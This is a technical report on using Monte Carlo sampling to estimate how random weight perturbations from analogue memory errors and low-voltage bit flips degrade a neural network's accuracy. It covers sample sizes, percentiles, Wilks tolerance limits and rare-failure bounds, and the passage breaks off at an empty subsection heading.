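# Monte Carlo sampling for estimating how badly random weight perturbations can damage a neural network's accuracy

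## What does it mean to perturb a network's weights at random?

Engineers use Monte Carlo sampling to estimate how much accuracy a trained neural network loses when something disturbs its weights. They draw many random disturbances, measure accuracy under each one, and study the spread of the results. The method matters most for hardware that sacrifices precision to save energy, because it rarely runs the network exactly as trained.

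### Accuracy as a function of the weights

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that multiply the inputs to these operations, and training adjusts them until the network's answers match a set of labelled examples. A small image classifier has tens of thousands of weights, and a larger one has millions. To classify an image, the computer makes a forward pass, in which it multiplies the pixel values by the first layer's weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

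Test accuracy is the share of examples, left out of training, that the network classifies correctly. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has a test set of 10,000 images, so each extra mistake lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Since the test set stays fixed, accuracy depends only on the weights. The trained weights w give accuracy A(w), called the nominal accuracy. A perturbation d is a list of changes, one for each weight, and the perturbed network has accuracy A(w + d). The better-known work on adversarial examples studies a different problem, in which an attacker alters the image and leaves the network unchanged.

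A small change to a network's weights can flip its answer, depending on the direction of the change. For example, a toy classifier multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the products, and answers "cat" when the total is positive. With weights 0.50 and −0.40 and inputs 1 and 1.2, the total is 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02, so the answer is "cat". Lowering both weights by 0.03 makes the total 0.47 − 0.516 = −0.046, which flips the answer. Raising both by the same amount makes the total 0.086, so the answer is still "cat".

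Some perturbations improve accuracy. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) describes a trained network written into a physical array of memristors, which are resistors whose resistance can be adjusted electrically. The network scored 89.71% in software and 90.07% on the array immediately after programming.

If d is random, the network's outputs and accuracy are random too. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment that ran one image through a network under 10,000 random weight perturbations. The change in each output score followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Accuracy measures how often the correct class still scores highest after such changes, and its distribution can look quite different, with a long tail of low values.

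### Analogue memory that misses its target

A conventional processor uses much of its energy moving weights between memory and the arithmetic units. Compute-in-memory chips avoid this movement by multiplying inside the memory. Their core is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a programmable device at each crossing. The device's conductance (how readily it passes current) represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. Each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up down the columns, so a whole layer's multiplications happen in one clock cycle.

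The weak point is programming, because an electrical pulse sets a conductance only approximately. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *SWIM*, model the programmed value as a Gaussian centred on the target, with a spread that doesn't depend on the target. The usual remedy is write-verify, in which the controller reads the conductance after each pulse and sends corrective pulses until the value is within a set margin of the target. Shim, Seo and Yu (2020), in *Two-step write–verify scheme and impact of the read noise*, tested a two-step version on a real array of hafnium-oxide cells holding two bits each, and the cells reached their target range within ten write-and-read loops per step. Write-verify is slow because the controller must verify each weight individually. Programming ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, can take more than a week, according to a figure cited in *SWIM*.

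Write-verify limits how far each weight can deviate from its intended value. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, assume a limit of 0.03 and apply it to six image classifiers with nominal accuracies between 65.23% and 99.12%. Much of the later argument about worst cases starts from their setting.

A weight usually spans several devices, and an error in the device holding the top bits matters most. With two bits per device, an 8-bit weight needs four devices, with place values of 1, 4, 16 and 64. The largest total error is therefore 85 times the device margin on a full scale of 255, or a third of the margin. The 2022 paper and its longer successor, *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023), both give the device margin as 0.1 and as 0.06 in the same passage. If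 the largest weight is scaled to 1, the first value yields a bound of 0.033 and the second 0.02. It seems safest to treat 0.03 as a separate assumption about the weights, which fits the "less than 3%" deviation both papers cite for write-verify.

The cap also holds only at the moment of checking. *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) measured analogue cells again 10, 30 and 60 days after programming. The stored values had drifted, and the cells that drifted more on average also varied more from one to another. Programming is also not the only source of error. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) simulates write noise, read noise and stuck cells as three separate disturbances. A stuck cell does not respond to corrective pulses, however many the controller sends.

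### Memory that flips bits

Ordinary digital memory can also perturb weights when it runs at low voltage. Lowering the supply voltage saves energy because dynamic power falls with the square of the voltage. Below a certain voltage, however, some cells return a 1 for a stored 0 or the reverse, and the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) estimate that a network able to tolerate 1% wrong bits would save roughly 30% of the energy used by on-chip memory.

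Their model assumes that every stored bit flips with the same probability, independently of the rest. The damage depends on which bit flips. In a signed 8-bit format, flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by 1/127 of the largest value the format can hold, whereas flipping the top bit moves it by about that entire value. At a 1% error rate, a network with a million 8-bit weights has 80,000 wrong bits on average, spread over about 8% of its weights. Unlike the analogue perturbation, this one leaves most weights unchanged and moves a few by a large amount.

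The number format matters just as much. At an error rate of only 0.05%, one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Stutz and colleagues tested fell from 95.4% accuracy to an average of 14.0% when all its layers shared one numerical range. With a separate range for each layer, it averaged 94.5%. The bit flips followed the same rule in both cases, but they changed the weights much more when the layers shared a range.

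In the extreme case, each weight is a single bit, and flipping it reverses the weight's sign. In *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied two such versions of the language model BERT. They cite measurements on one memory chip in which accepting 1% wrong bits saved 71.6% of dynamic power. One of the models, which classifies whether a passage answers a question, began to degrade only above a 5% error rate. At 10%, its accuracy dropped from 90.6% to 66%, averaged over five random injections of errors.

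### A law is not a tolerance set

Possible changes to the weights can be described by a perturbation law or a tolerance set, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. A perturbation law is a probability distribution that specifies how often each kind of perturbation occurs. A tester needs one to sample perturbations at random. A tolerance set is the collection of all perturbations regarded as possible, with no probabilities attached. For example, "every weight within 0.03 of its intended value" describes a tolerance set in the shape of a box with one dimension per weight.

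Write-verify enforces something like a tolerance set, but it does not by itself determine how the weight errors are distributed within that set. Each distribution below keeps both of the toy classifier's weights within 0.03 of their intended values, but the probability that the answer flips, given in the right-hand column, differs between them.

| How the two changes arise | Probability of a flipped answer |
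|---|---|
| Each drawn evenly from −0.03 to 0.03 | 24% |
| Each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01, redrawn if it leaves the box | 10% |
| Each exactly +0.03 or −0.03, by coin toss | 25% |
| One change drawn evenly from −0.03 to 0.03 and applied to both weights | 35% |

The probability varies by a factor of more than three, but the lowest total in the box is −0.046 in every row because it depends only on the box.

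Real devices differ in this way. In *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023) model one type of cell with the same spread at all four storage levels, and two others whose middle levels have either twice or four times the spread of the outer ones. Stutz and colleagues show measurements of a chip whose faulty bits line up along columns instead of occurring independently.

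A probability distribution over weight perturbations can also lack a useful tolerance set. The Gaussian distribution in the 2023 paper has no cap, so arbitrarily large errors are possible, though very unlikely. Independent bit flips can produce any pattern of errors, including one that overwrites the entire network with another. Looking for the worst case among all possible perturbations is then pointless, so someone has to choose which ones to allow. For deliberate attacks, Stutz and colleagues allow at most a fixed number of bit flips in total and at most one per weight.

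Engineers may instead have a specification but no statistics. In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulate an optical processor with 32 physical settings, each known only to within a tolerance. One component, for example, may sit up to 0.3 pixels out of place. The tolerances define a box of possible settings but no probability distribution over it. To test at random, the researchers assume that every setting is drawn uniformly from its range, and any probability they report depends on that assumption.

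### Four quantities a tester may want

Three of the quantities that testers report depend on the law, and one depends on the tolerance set.

- Mean accuracy is the average of A(w + d) when d follows the law.
- The k-th percentile accuracy is the value that the perturbed network falls below in k per cent of draws. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a 1st percentile accuracy of 0.912 means that accuracy exceeds 0.912 in 99% of cases.
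- The failure probability, p, is the probability that accuracy falls below a threshold fixed in advance. It turns the percentile around: the tester chooses the accuracy and asks for the probability.
- Worst-case accuracy is the minimum of A(w + d) over every d in the tolerance set, however improbable that d may be.

*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the first, second and fourth of these for the same kind of chip. People disagree about which of them a safety case should rest on, as discussed near the end of the report.

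An invented example helps. A network has a nominal accuracy of 91.0%. A tester makes 20 runs, each with one random perturbation held fixed over the whole test set, and sorts the accuracies (in per cent):

78.3, 84.6, 88.7, 89.4, 89.9, 90.2, 90.4, 90.5, 90.6, 90.7, 90.8, 90.8, 90.9, 91.0, 91.0, 91.1, 91.2, 91.2, 91.3, 91.4

The mean is 89.7%, not far below nominal. The 10th percentile is 84.6%, which is the sorted value in position 20 × 10% = 2, following the rule in the 2023 paper by Yan and colleagues. If the threshold for failure is 85%, two runs out of 20 fail, and the estimate of p is 10%. Each figure estimates the intended quantity, but only roughly, and another 20 runs would give somewhat different values.

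No such calculation yields the worst case. The lowest value on the list, 78.3%, is the sampled worst. If the perturbation that produced it lies in the tolerance set, the worst-case accuracy is 78.3% or lower, but the sample doesn't establish how much lower. These 20 numbers could easily have come from either of two networks that behave identically almost everywhere in the box, even if one never drops below 78% and the other drops to 3% in a small corner that a random draw will almost never hit. Similarly, widening the tolerance set from 0.03 to 0.05 while keeping the same network and sampling law may lower the worst case a long way without changing the list.

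Many papers report error instead of accuracy. For a classifier, error is 100% minus accuracy, so the lowest sampled accuracy above becomes the highest error, 21.7%, and the 10th percentile accuracy of 84.6% becomes a 90th percentile error of 15.4%. Stutz and colleagues report the drop to 14.0% accuracy as a test error of 86.01%. The error that Roy and colleagues report has no matching accuracy, because their network predicts physical fields such as pressure. They measure the size of the discrepancy relative to the size of the true field, so a larger number again means a worse device.

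## How is a Monte Carlo test run, and why is it the usual first choice?

A tester gets a list like the 20 accuracies above from a short loop. Yan and colleagues wrote it out as an eleven-line algorithm in their July 2023 paper on low percentiles. It works like this:

1. Fix the perturbation law. In the paper, every memory device gets a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Draw one perturbation, which means one random error for each device in the network.
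3. Add the perturbation to the trained weights and hold it there while the network classifies the whole test set.
4. Record the accuracy.
5. Restore the trained weights and return to step 2, until there are N recorded accuracies.
6. Sort the accuracies from lowest to highest.
7. Read off the statistic. The k-th percentile accuracy is the value in position N × k%.

Device errors must be converted to weight errors before step 3. In LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, each four-bit weight is stored on two devices with place values 1 and 4. If σ is 0.1 (a tenth of the gap between neighbouring storage levels), the weight error has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(1² + 4²)/15, or a little under 3% of the largest weight. Yan and colleagues made 10,000 runs, so their 1st percentile is the 100th lowest accuracy. An ordinarily trained LeNet scored 99.01% without perturbation, but its 1st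 percentile accuracy was 70.72% at σ = 0.1 and 19.81% at σ = 0.2.

If the list in step 7 is indexed from zero, like the loop in the paper's pseudocode, it returns the next value above the intended one. This hardly matters with 10,000 runs, but in the earlier 20-run example it changes the 10th percentile from 84.6% to 88.7%.

### What to hold and what to redraw

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static from dynamic noise in language models run on analogue chips. Static noise is mainly programming error, which is the same for every input. Dynamic noise changes as the chip runs, and includes the slow drift of stored values and read noise, which is fluctuation in the devices and circuits as the chip uses its weights.

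A sensible test draws the programming error once per run and new read noise each time the weights are used. *ASSERT* (2026) does this for diffusion models on analogue hardware. These models generate an image in many small steps, and the simulated weight errors stay fixed through all the steps of a run, while a separate noise term on the outputs changes with each matrix multiplication. The simulator in *RACE-AIMC* also keeps one noise pattern per simulated chip, because a real chip's pattern does not change between inferences.

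Redrawing the programming error for every image, instead of holding it fixed for a whole run, gives the right mean accuracy but hides the low tail. Suppose one chip in 100 scores 50% and the other 99 score 90%. With the error held fixed, about one run in 100 scores 50%. Redrawing it for every image mixes thousands of different chips into each run, so nearly all runs score within a point of 89.6%. Holding read noise fixed for a whole run causes the opposite problem, because the runs then differ from each other more than real chips would.

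The same question comes up for bit errors. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) assume that a faulty cell gives the wrong value on every access. They describe most errors on the three chips they measured as persistent, but according to the rates in their appendix, persistent errors make up less than half of the total on each chip.

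### Independent or correlated errors

Most simulations draw each device's error independently. Yan and colleagues do this too, although they note that fabrication defects can affect a whole neighbourhood of devices or the whole chip. Assuming independence can greatly understate the total error. If a column adds up 1,000 independent errors of equal typical size, they largely cancel, and the total has a standard deviation about 32 times that of a single error. If every pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.01, the total's standard deviation rises to about 105 times.

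Stutz and colleagues tested one network with error patterns from two real chips. The first chip's errors were scattered, with about 2.75% of bits wrong, and the network's test error was 9.37%. The second was the column-aligned chip mentioned earlier, where only about 1.08% of bits were wrong but the test error was still 9.00%. Alignment may not fully explain why fewer wrong bits led to a similar test error, because the second chip's errors also tended to turn 0s into 1s.

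The tester also has to choose a probability distribution for the perturbations. A Gaussian with the same spread for every weight is convenient, but recent work often uses noise that more closely matches the hardware. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a Gaussian whose spread depends on the weight's value. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) replaces the idealised Gaussian with noise fitted to measurements from hundreds of chips, and checks the fit against held-out measurements. That noise affects a language model's stored intermediate results rather than its weights, but the same approach would work for weights.

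### How much of the test set

Step 3 uses the whole test set, which takes a lot of computation for large models. *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) evaluates language models on simulated analogue hardware across 22 tasks. For tasks with at least 128 labelled examples, it uses a fixed random sample of 128 and reports the seed. A single example then changes the score by 0.8 percentage points.

Using the same subset of examples for every run makes the runs comparable, but if that subset is unrepresentative, extra runs will not correct the error. Choosing a new subset for each run is worse for estimating a percentile, because the random choice of examples adds to the spread in measured accuracy. For example, a network that scores 90% and suffers no damage would still show a 1st percentile accuracy of about 84% on random subsets of 128 examples.

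### Recorded seeds and the 50 simulated chips

A random-number generator restarted from the same seed produces the same draws. Recording the seeds therefore lets other people repeat a test and lets the tester apply identical perturbations to two networks.

Stutz and colleagues built their random bit-error test around this idea. They simulate 50 chips. For each chip, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every bit of every weight, using recorded seeds and drawing only once. At a bit error rate of p, a bit flips if its number is no greater than p. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 5.5 million weights of 8 bits each, so each chip is represented by 44 million numbers, and a 1% error rate flips about 440,000 bits. Raising p keeps the old errors and adds new ones, much as lowering the voltage does on a real chip. They test every network on the same 50 chips at every error rate and report the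 mean and standard deviation of the 50 test errors.

Shared draws make the comparison between two networks more precise if a chip that is bad for one tends to be bad for the other. Suppose each network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points across chips, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.8. The difference in accuracy then has a standard deviation of 3.8 points on shared chips, compared with 8.5 points if each network gets its own chips. The benefit shrinks when the networks have different layouts, because the same bad cell then holds unrelated weights.

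Reusing the same error patterns is also risky. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern at a 2.5% error rate. Its test error was 7.41% under that pattern but 61.59% under random patterns at the same rate. Choosing the best of many designs on the same 50 chips is a much milder version of this mistake, and using new seeds for the final test avoids it.

### Why testers start with random sampling

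Most research on these accelerators uses Monte Carlo simulation to assess robustness, according to Yan and colleagues. Simulators such as *MemIntelli* (2025), which models memristor hardware, also include a Monte Carlo tool. The *MemIntelli* paper describes the method as among the most important in circuit design.

Monte Carlo testing is appealing partly because it gives unbiased estimates of the mean and the failure probability. Over many repetitions of the test, the sample mean averages out to the true mean under the perturbation distribution, and the share of runs below a threshold averages out to the failure probability. A sample percentile is only approximately unbiased, but its bias shrinks as N grows. The worst sampled result behaves differently, and a later section covers it.

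Monte Carlo sampling also remains practical for networks with many weights, because the standard error of the mean accuracy (its typical distance from the true value) depends only on the number of runs, N, and on how widely accuracy varies between runs. Testing every combination of just the two extreme values of 20 weights would take over a million runs, and real networks have millions of weights.

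The weights can still matter by affecting that variation. Stutz and colleagues compared classifiers of identical size at a 1% bit error rate. A classifier trained without limits on its weights had an average test error of 32.05%, with a standard deviation of 6 points across the 50 chips. Another, trained with its weights confined to a narrow range, averaged 8.93% with a standard deviation of 0.46 points. With the same 50 runs, the second average is therefore estimated about 13 times as precisely.

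Stutz and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the true average error, over new images and new error patterns, can exceed the measured one. The bound depends on the number of test images, the number of patterns and the confidence level, but not on the number of weights. It requires the patterns to be independent of each other but allows dependence between errors within a pattern, so it also covers distributions that produce column-aligned errors.

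The bound is loose, however. With a million patterns and 10,000 images, it leaves a margin of 4.1 percentage points at 99% confidence. Ten times as many images would cut the margin to 1.7 points, so with that many patterns, the margin is limited mainly by the size of the test set. For 50 patterns and 10,000 images, the same formula gives a margin of 56 points, which is too wide to be useful, so the measured spread is a better way to judge the 50-chip results.

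The method is also practical because it needs only an accuracy figure from each run, so it works with any simulator, including one that cannot compute gradients. It also works on physical chips. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, includes measurements on a cluster of 16 analogue chips. Reprogramming a physical chip, though, gives new programming errors but leaves its manufacturing defects unchanged, so sampling those defects takes many chips.

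The runs are independent, so a tester with 100 processors can do 100 at once. When a single run is too slow, an approximation may help. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) describes a transistor-level Monte Carlo simulation of its complete system as computationally prohibitive. Instead, it simulates one neuron circuit many times and keeps the results as a pool. It then assigns each neuron in a simpler model of the system a random result from the pool. This cuts off the tail of the distribution, because no neuron in the simpler model can deviate further than the most extreme one in the pool.

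### How many runs studies have used

There has never been a standard number of random draws. In *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators*, Yan, Juan and colleagues (2021) searched 2,000 network designs for one that tolerates device errors, scoring each under either 5 or 100 random perturbations. They then made 10,000 runs on the winners. The network chosen with 5 draws per candidate averaged 75.94% accuracy, and the one chosen with 100 averaged 79.84%. An earlier search method that used a single draw had found a network averaging 73.45%. That figure comes from a separate publication, so the number of draws may not explain the whole gap, but a search that scores candidates on one draw will tend to favour those that happened to get a mild perturbation.

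The 50 chips of Stutz and colleagues date from the same period, and their appendix also mentions a test with a million patterns.

Three accounts of normal practice then appeared within about six months, and their figures differ widely. In July 2023, Yan and colleagues put existing practice at around 300 runs, which they called empirically sufficient, citing the central limit theorem. In December 2023, Yan and colleagues put it at around 10,000. In January 2024, Shi and Hashimoto complained of "very few" runs, "only 10 samples", in a conference tutorial, *Toward Robust Neural Network Computation on Emerging Crossbar-based Hardware and Digital Systems*.

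All three accounts share an author, Yiyu Shi, and none of them is a systematic survey. The two papers cite different studies for their figures. Each figure also suits the argument it appears in, since the tutorial criticises existing tests for using too few runs and the December paper criticises them for being too slow. The theorem cited in July describes how an average behaves as runs accumulate, but the number of runs required still depends on the spread of the results and the precision the tester wants.

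The December paper also includes a stress test of 100,000 runs, designed to show that even this many draws miss the worst perturbations an optimiser finds.

More recent studies, from 2025 and 2026, often use fewer runs when each run tests a complete system. *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025) uses 200 runs to measure average accuracy, and by default averages its results over at least five repetitions of each experiment. The test of the spiking system described above also used 200 random versions. Tests of language models can use far fewer, and Gao and colleagues averaged only five random injections of bit errors into BERT. Five runs can reveal a large average drop in accuracy, but they are too few to estimate a low percentile, because the 1st percentile of five values would fall at position 0.05 in the list, before the first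 value.

Some circuit-level papers report 1,000 runs, but each run is a circuit simulation rather than an accuracy measurement over a full test set, so these counts should not be compared with the 200 or the 10,000. *STRIDe* (2026) simulates a memory array 1,000 times for each possible output level to see whether the currents for neighbouring levels overlap. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) compares a faster method of bounding the outputs with 1,000 circuit simulations.

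### What "converged" means

A tester can keep going until the results settle instead of fixing the number of runs, N, in advance. Yan and colleagues describe the usual practice as repeating the runs until the distribution of accuracies converges. In practice, people have usually checked the average. Yan and colleagues' December 2023 paper cites empirical studies in which 10,000 runs were adequate for average accuracy, but adds that there is no concrete theoretical guarantee.

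The average accuracy can settle long before the first serious failure appears. Suppose a network scores 90% under almost every perturbation but 10% under one in 10,000, so its true mean accuracy is 89.992%. There is about a 90% chance that 1,000 runs include no failure. The running average would then stay at 90%, within a hundredth of a percentage point of the true mean, and a tester who stopped there would have learned almost nothing about the failure.

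Qin and colleagues make the same point about real simulations, where the average statistics can look converged, even at 100,000 runs, while the sample misses the tail failures by a wide margin. Anyone claiming convergence should therefore say which statistic has converged. A low percentile takes more runs to converge than the mean because it depends on fewer values. With 300 runs, for example, the 1st percentile is the third-lowest accuracy.

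## How many runs do the average, a low percentile and a rare failure each need?

Yan and colleagues described 300 runs as usual practice. That many runs estimate average accuracy well but the 1st percentile poorly. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 draws will most likely not appear in 300 runs.

The formulas below assume independent draws from the correct perturbation law. More runs will not correct a wrong law.

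### The average

The standard error of the average is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of accuracy across the N runs. If s is 2 percentage points, 300 runs give a standard error of 2/√300, or 0.12 points. The true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the sample average about 95% of the time, so the tester can report the average to within 0.23 points.

A tester who wants a 95% interval of ±h needs N = (1.96 × s/h)² runs. With s = 2 and h = 0.1, that is about 1,540 runs. Halving the interval would take four times as many.

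The number of runs also grows with the square of the spread, so no single number suits every network, even for the average. Two of the classifiers that Stutz and colleagues tested at a 1% bit error rate had standard deviations of 6 and 0.46 points. Measuring the average to within 0.1 points would take about 13,800 runs for the first and 82 for the second.

The tester also has to estimate s from the runs, and one rare bad result can account for most of it. In the earlier list of 20 accuracies, the standard deviation is 3.1 points and the standard error of the mean is 0.7. Most of that spread comes from the run at 78.3%. Without that run, the standard deviation would be 1.5 points, and the formula would give a quarter as many runs.

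### Reading a percentile from a sorted list

The 1st percentile accuracy from 300 runs is the third-lowest accuracy in the sample, which is a weak basis for a safety claim.

Each run has a 1% chance of falling below the true 1st percentile, so the number of runs out of 300 that do so follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 3. There is a 42% chance that two or fewer runs fall below it, in which case the third-lowest value overestimates the percentile and the network looks better than it is. With the zero-based indexing mentioned earlier, the code would return the fourth-lowest value, and the chance of an overestimate would rise to 65%.

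By the same distribution, the third-lowest of 300 values lies between the 0.2nd and the 2.4th percentile in 95% of tests. The network could therefore fall below an accuracy reported as the 1st percentile anywhere from once in 500 draws to once in 40. With 10,000 runs, the corresponding range for the 100th-lowest value is the 0.8th to the 1.2th percentile.

Converting this into points of accuracy requires the density of results near the percentile. For large N, the standard error of a percentile is approximately √(q(1 − q)/N)/f, where q is the percentile as a fraction (0.01 for the 1st) and f is the density of the accuracy distribution at that point. A percentile in a long, thin tail is hard to measure because f is small there.

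Yan and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±0.9 points for a 1st percentile accuracy based on 10,000 runs. By the formula, that width implies that only about 0.2% of runs fall within each percentage point of accuracy in that part of the tail. With 300 runs, the interval would widen by a factor of √(10,000/300), to roughly ±5 points. Narrowing it to ±0.1 points would take about 810,000 runs, whereas 1,540 gave the same precision for the average of runs with a spread of 2 points.

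Yan and colleagues use the estimate that takes less computation in their own training method. The method trains three copies of a network with different amounts of injected noise, estimates the 1st percentile of each from 300 runs after every round of training, and keeps the best copy. They acknowledge that these estimates are imperfect, but argue that repeating the comparison over many rounds reduces the harm. That seems reasonable during training, since the next round can correct a wrong choice, but a final safety figure has no later round to correct it.

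### Wilks's tolerance limits

A tester with few runs can make a more cautious claim by finding a value that is very unlikely to lie above the percentile, rather than estimating the percentile itself. The statistician Wilks introduced this approach in 1941, and it works for any continuous distribution.

Suppose a tester makes 59 runs and takes the lowest accuracy. Each run has a 95% chance of missing the worst 5% of the distribution, so all 59 miss it with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. In the other 95.2% of tests, the lowest accuracy is at or below the true 5th percentile. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of perturbations would leave accuracy at or above that lowest value.

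For the worst 1%, the condition is 0.99^N ≤ 0.05, which requires 299 runs. A test of 300 runs is therefore just enough for a 95% confidence statement about the 1st percentile, but the tester has to report the lowest value. Reporting the third-lowest value would take more than twice as many runs.

| Value reported | Runs needed for the worst 5% | Runs needed for the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 59 | 299 |
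| Second-lowest | 93 | 473 |
| Third-lowest | 124 | 628 |

Each entry is the smallest N for which at least one, two or three runs land in the tail with 95% probability. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula as a binomial sum and notes that the limits are often more extreme than necessary because a rank must be a whole number. With 1,000 runs, for example, the fifth-lowest value bounds the 1st percentile with 97.1% confidence and the sixth-lowest with only 93.4%, so a tester who wants 95% has to use the fifth-lowest.

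Nuclear engineers have used these limits for years to analyse reactor simulations. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the limits' popularity to their simplicity and to how well they fit existing regulation. The engineers look for a maximum, such as a peak temperature, instead of a minimum, but the arithmetic is the same.

The method also has critics in that field. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai object that repeating the search for the limit has a non-negligible probability of giving a higher value. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated samples of 59 values each. The samples' maxima varied widely, and a new sample had a 50% chance of having a higher maximum than the previous one.

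That 50% is unavoidable, because two samples of the same size are equally likely to contain the larger maximum. It is consistent with Wilks's guarantee, which already allows for random variation between samples. But that variation matters if a manufacturer can repeat a failed test. A network that falls below the required accuracy in 5.5% of draws passes a single 59-run test only 3.6% of the time, but it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

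Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, examined the fluctuation in 3,500 reactor calculations. The formula gave the intended 95% confidence, but the limit taken from the most extreme run fluctuated as much as the uncertainty it was supposed to cover. Lee recommends taking the limit from the third most extreme run or a less extreme one.

*Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a less extreme rank gives a steadier limit but takes more runs. For a network's accuracy, the lowest of 59 values can plausibly lie anywhere from the 0.04th to the 6th percentile, and the third-lowest of 124 anywhere from about the 0.5th to the 5.7th. Both protect against overstating the 5th percentile, but the lowest of 59 will often understate it severely, so a good network may fail the test.

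A model can also pass the test even though some of its devices would fail. Roy and colleagues applied the 59-run test to their simulated optical processor, using the error in a predicted pressure. For five of their models, the largest error among 59 random devices was between 4.51% and 4.92%, so all five passed at a threshold of 5%. Yet when they tested 1,000 random devices for each model, between 0.1% and 0.8% exceeded that threshold. Three other models passed at a threshold of 2%, which 0.4% to 2.6% of their devices exceeded. These results are consistent with the test's guarantee, which allows up to 5% of devices to exceed the threshold. An engineer who needs fewer than one failure in 1,000 has to run a different test.

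### Seeing a rare failure and measuring one

If a failure has probability p, a single run avoids it with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one sighting is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 1/1,000, this gives a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure after 300 runs and a 63% chance after 1,000. Although 1,000 runs produce one failure on average, there is still more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

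Setting the expression equal to 0.95 gives N = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, N is about 3/p. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 draws needs about 3,000 runs, and one that occurs once in a million needs about 3 million.

Estimating how often a failure happens takes many more runs than seeing it once. The natural estimate of p is the number of failures divided by N. The number of failures has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)), which is close to √(Np) for small p, so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). Reducing that error to 10% requires 100 expected failures, or about 100/p runs.

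| Failure probability | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Runs for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 100 million |

Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the same rule in powers of ten: estimating a failure probability of 10^−r with a 10% error takes 10^(r+2) samples. They consider aerospace and nuclear simulations, where plain sampling is impractical because a single run can take days of processor time. Methods that deliberately produce more failures, explained in a later section, can reduce the number of runs.

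The 10% in this rule is one standard error. A 95% interval of ±10% takes almost four times as many runs, about 384/p.

Three failures in 3,000 runs give an estimate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%, a factor of 14. With 100 failures in 100,000 runs, the estimate is the same and the interval narrows to 0.08% to 0.12%. The tester doesn't know p in advance, so they can't set N to exactly 100/p. They can instead keep sampling until 100 failures have appeared, since the relative error depends almost entirely on that count.

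### When no run fails

Many tests of a good network end without a failure. The estimate of p is then zero, which is too optimistic, but the tester can still work out how large p might be.

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. When no run fails, the tester can reject any p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that isn't rejected is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N, an approximation known as the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at most 0.30%.

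The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Its upper end is the value of p at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur with a small fixed probability. With that probability set at 5%, one failure in 1,000 runs gives an upper bound of 0.47% and two failures give 0.63%. For the earlier list of 20 accuracies, where two runs fell below the threshold, the estimate of 10% is very imprecise, with a two-sided 95% interval from 1.2% to 32%.

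Published bounds can differ because some are one-sided and others two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% beyond each end, so its upper end is higher than a one-sided 95% bound. For no failures in 1,000 runs, the upper end is 0.37%, as Roy and colleagues report. On its own, that figure is a one-sided 97.5% bound. Roy and colleagues also drew 100,000 devices for each of four models, one per prediction task, and again saw no failures, which lowered the upper end to 0.0037%.

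These bounds limit only how often failures occur. The next section covers how severe an unseen failure could be.

#### Testing many models

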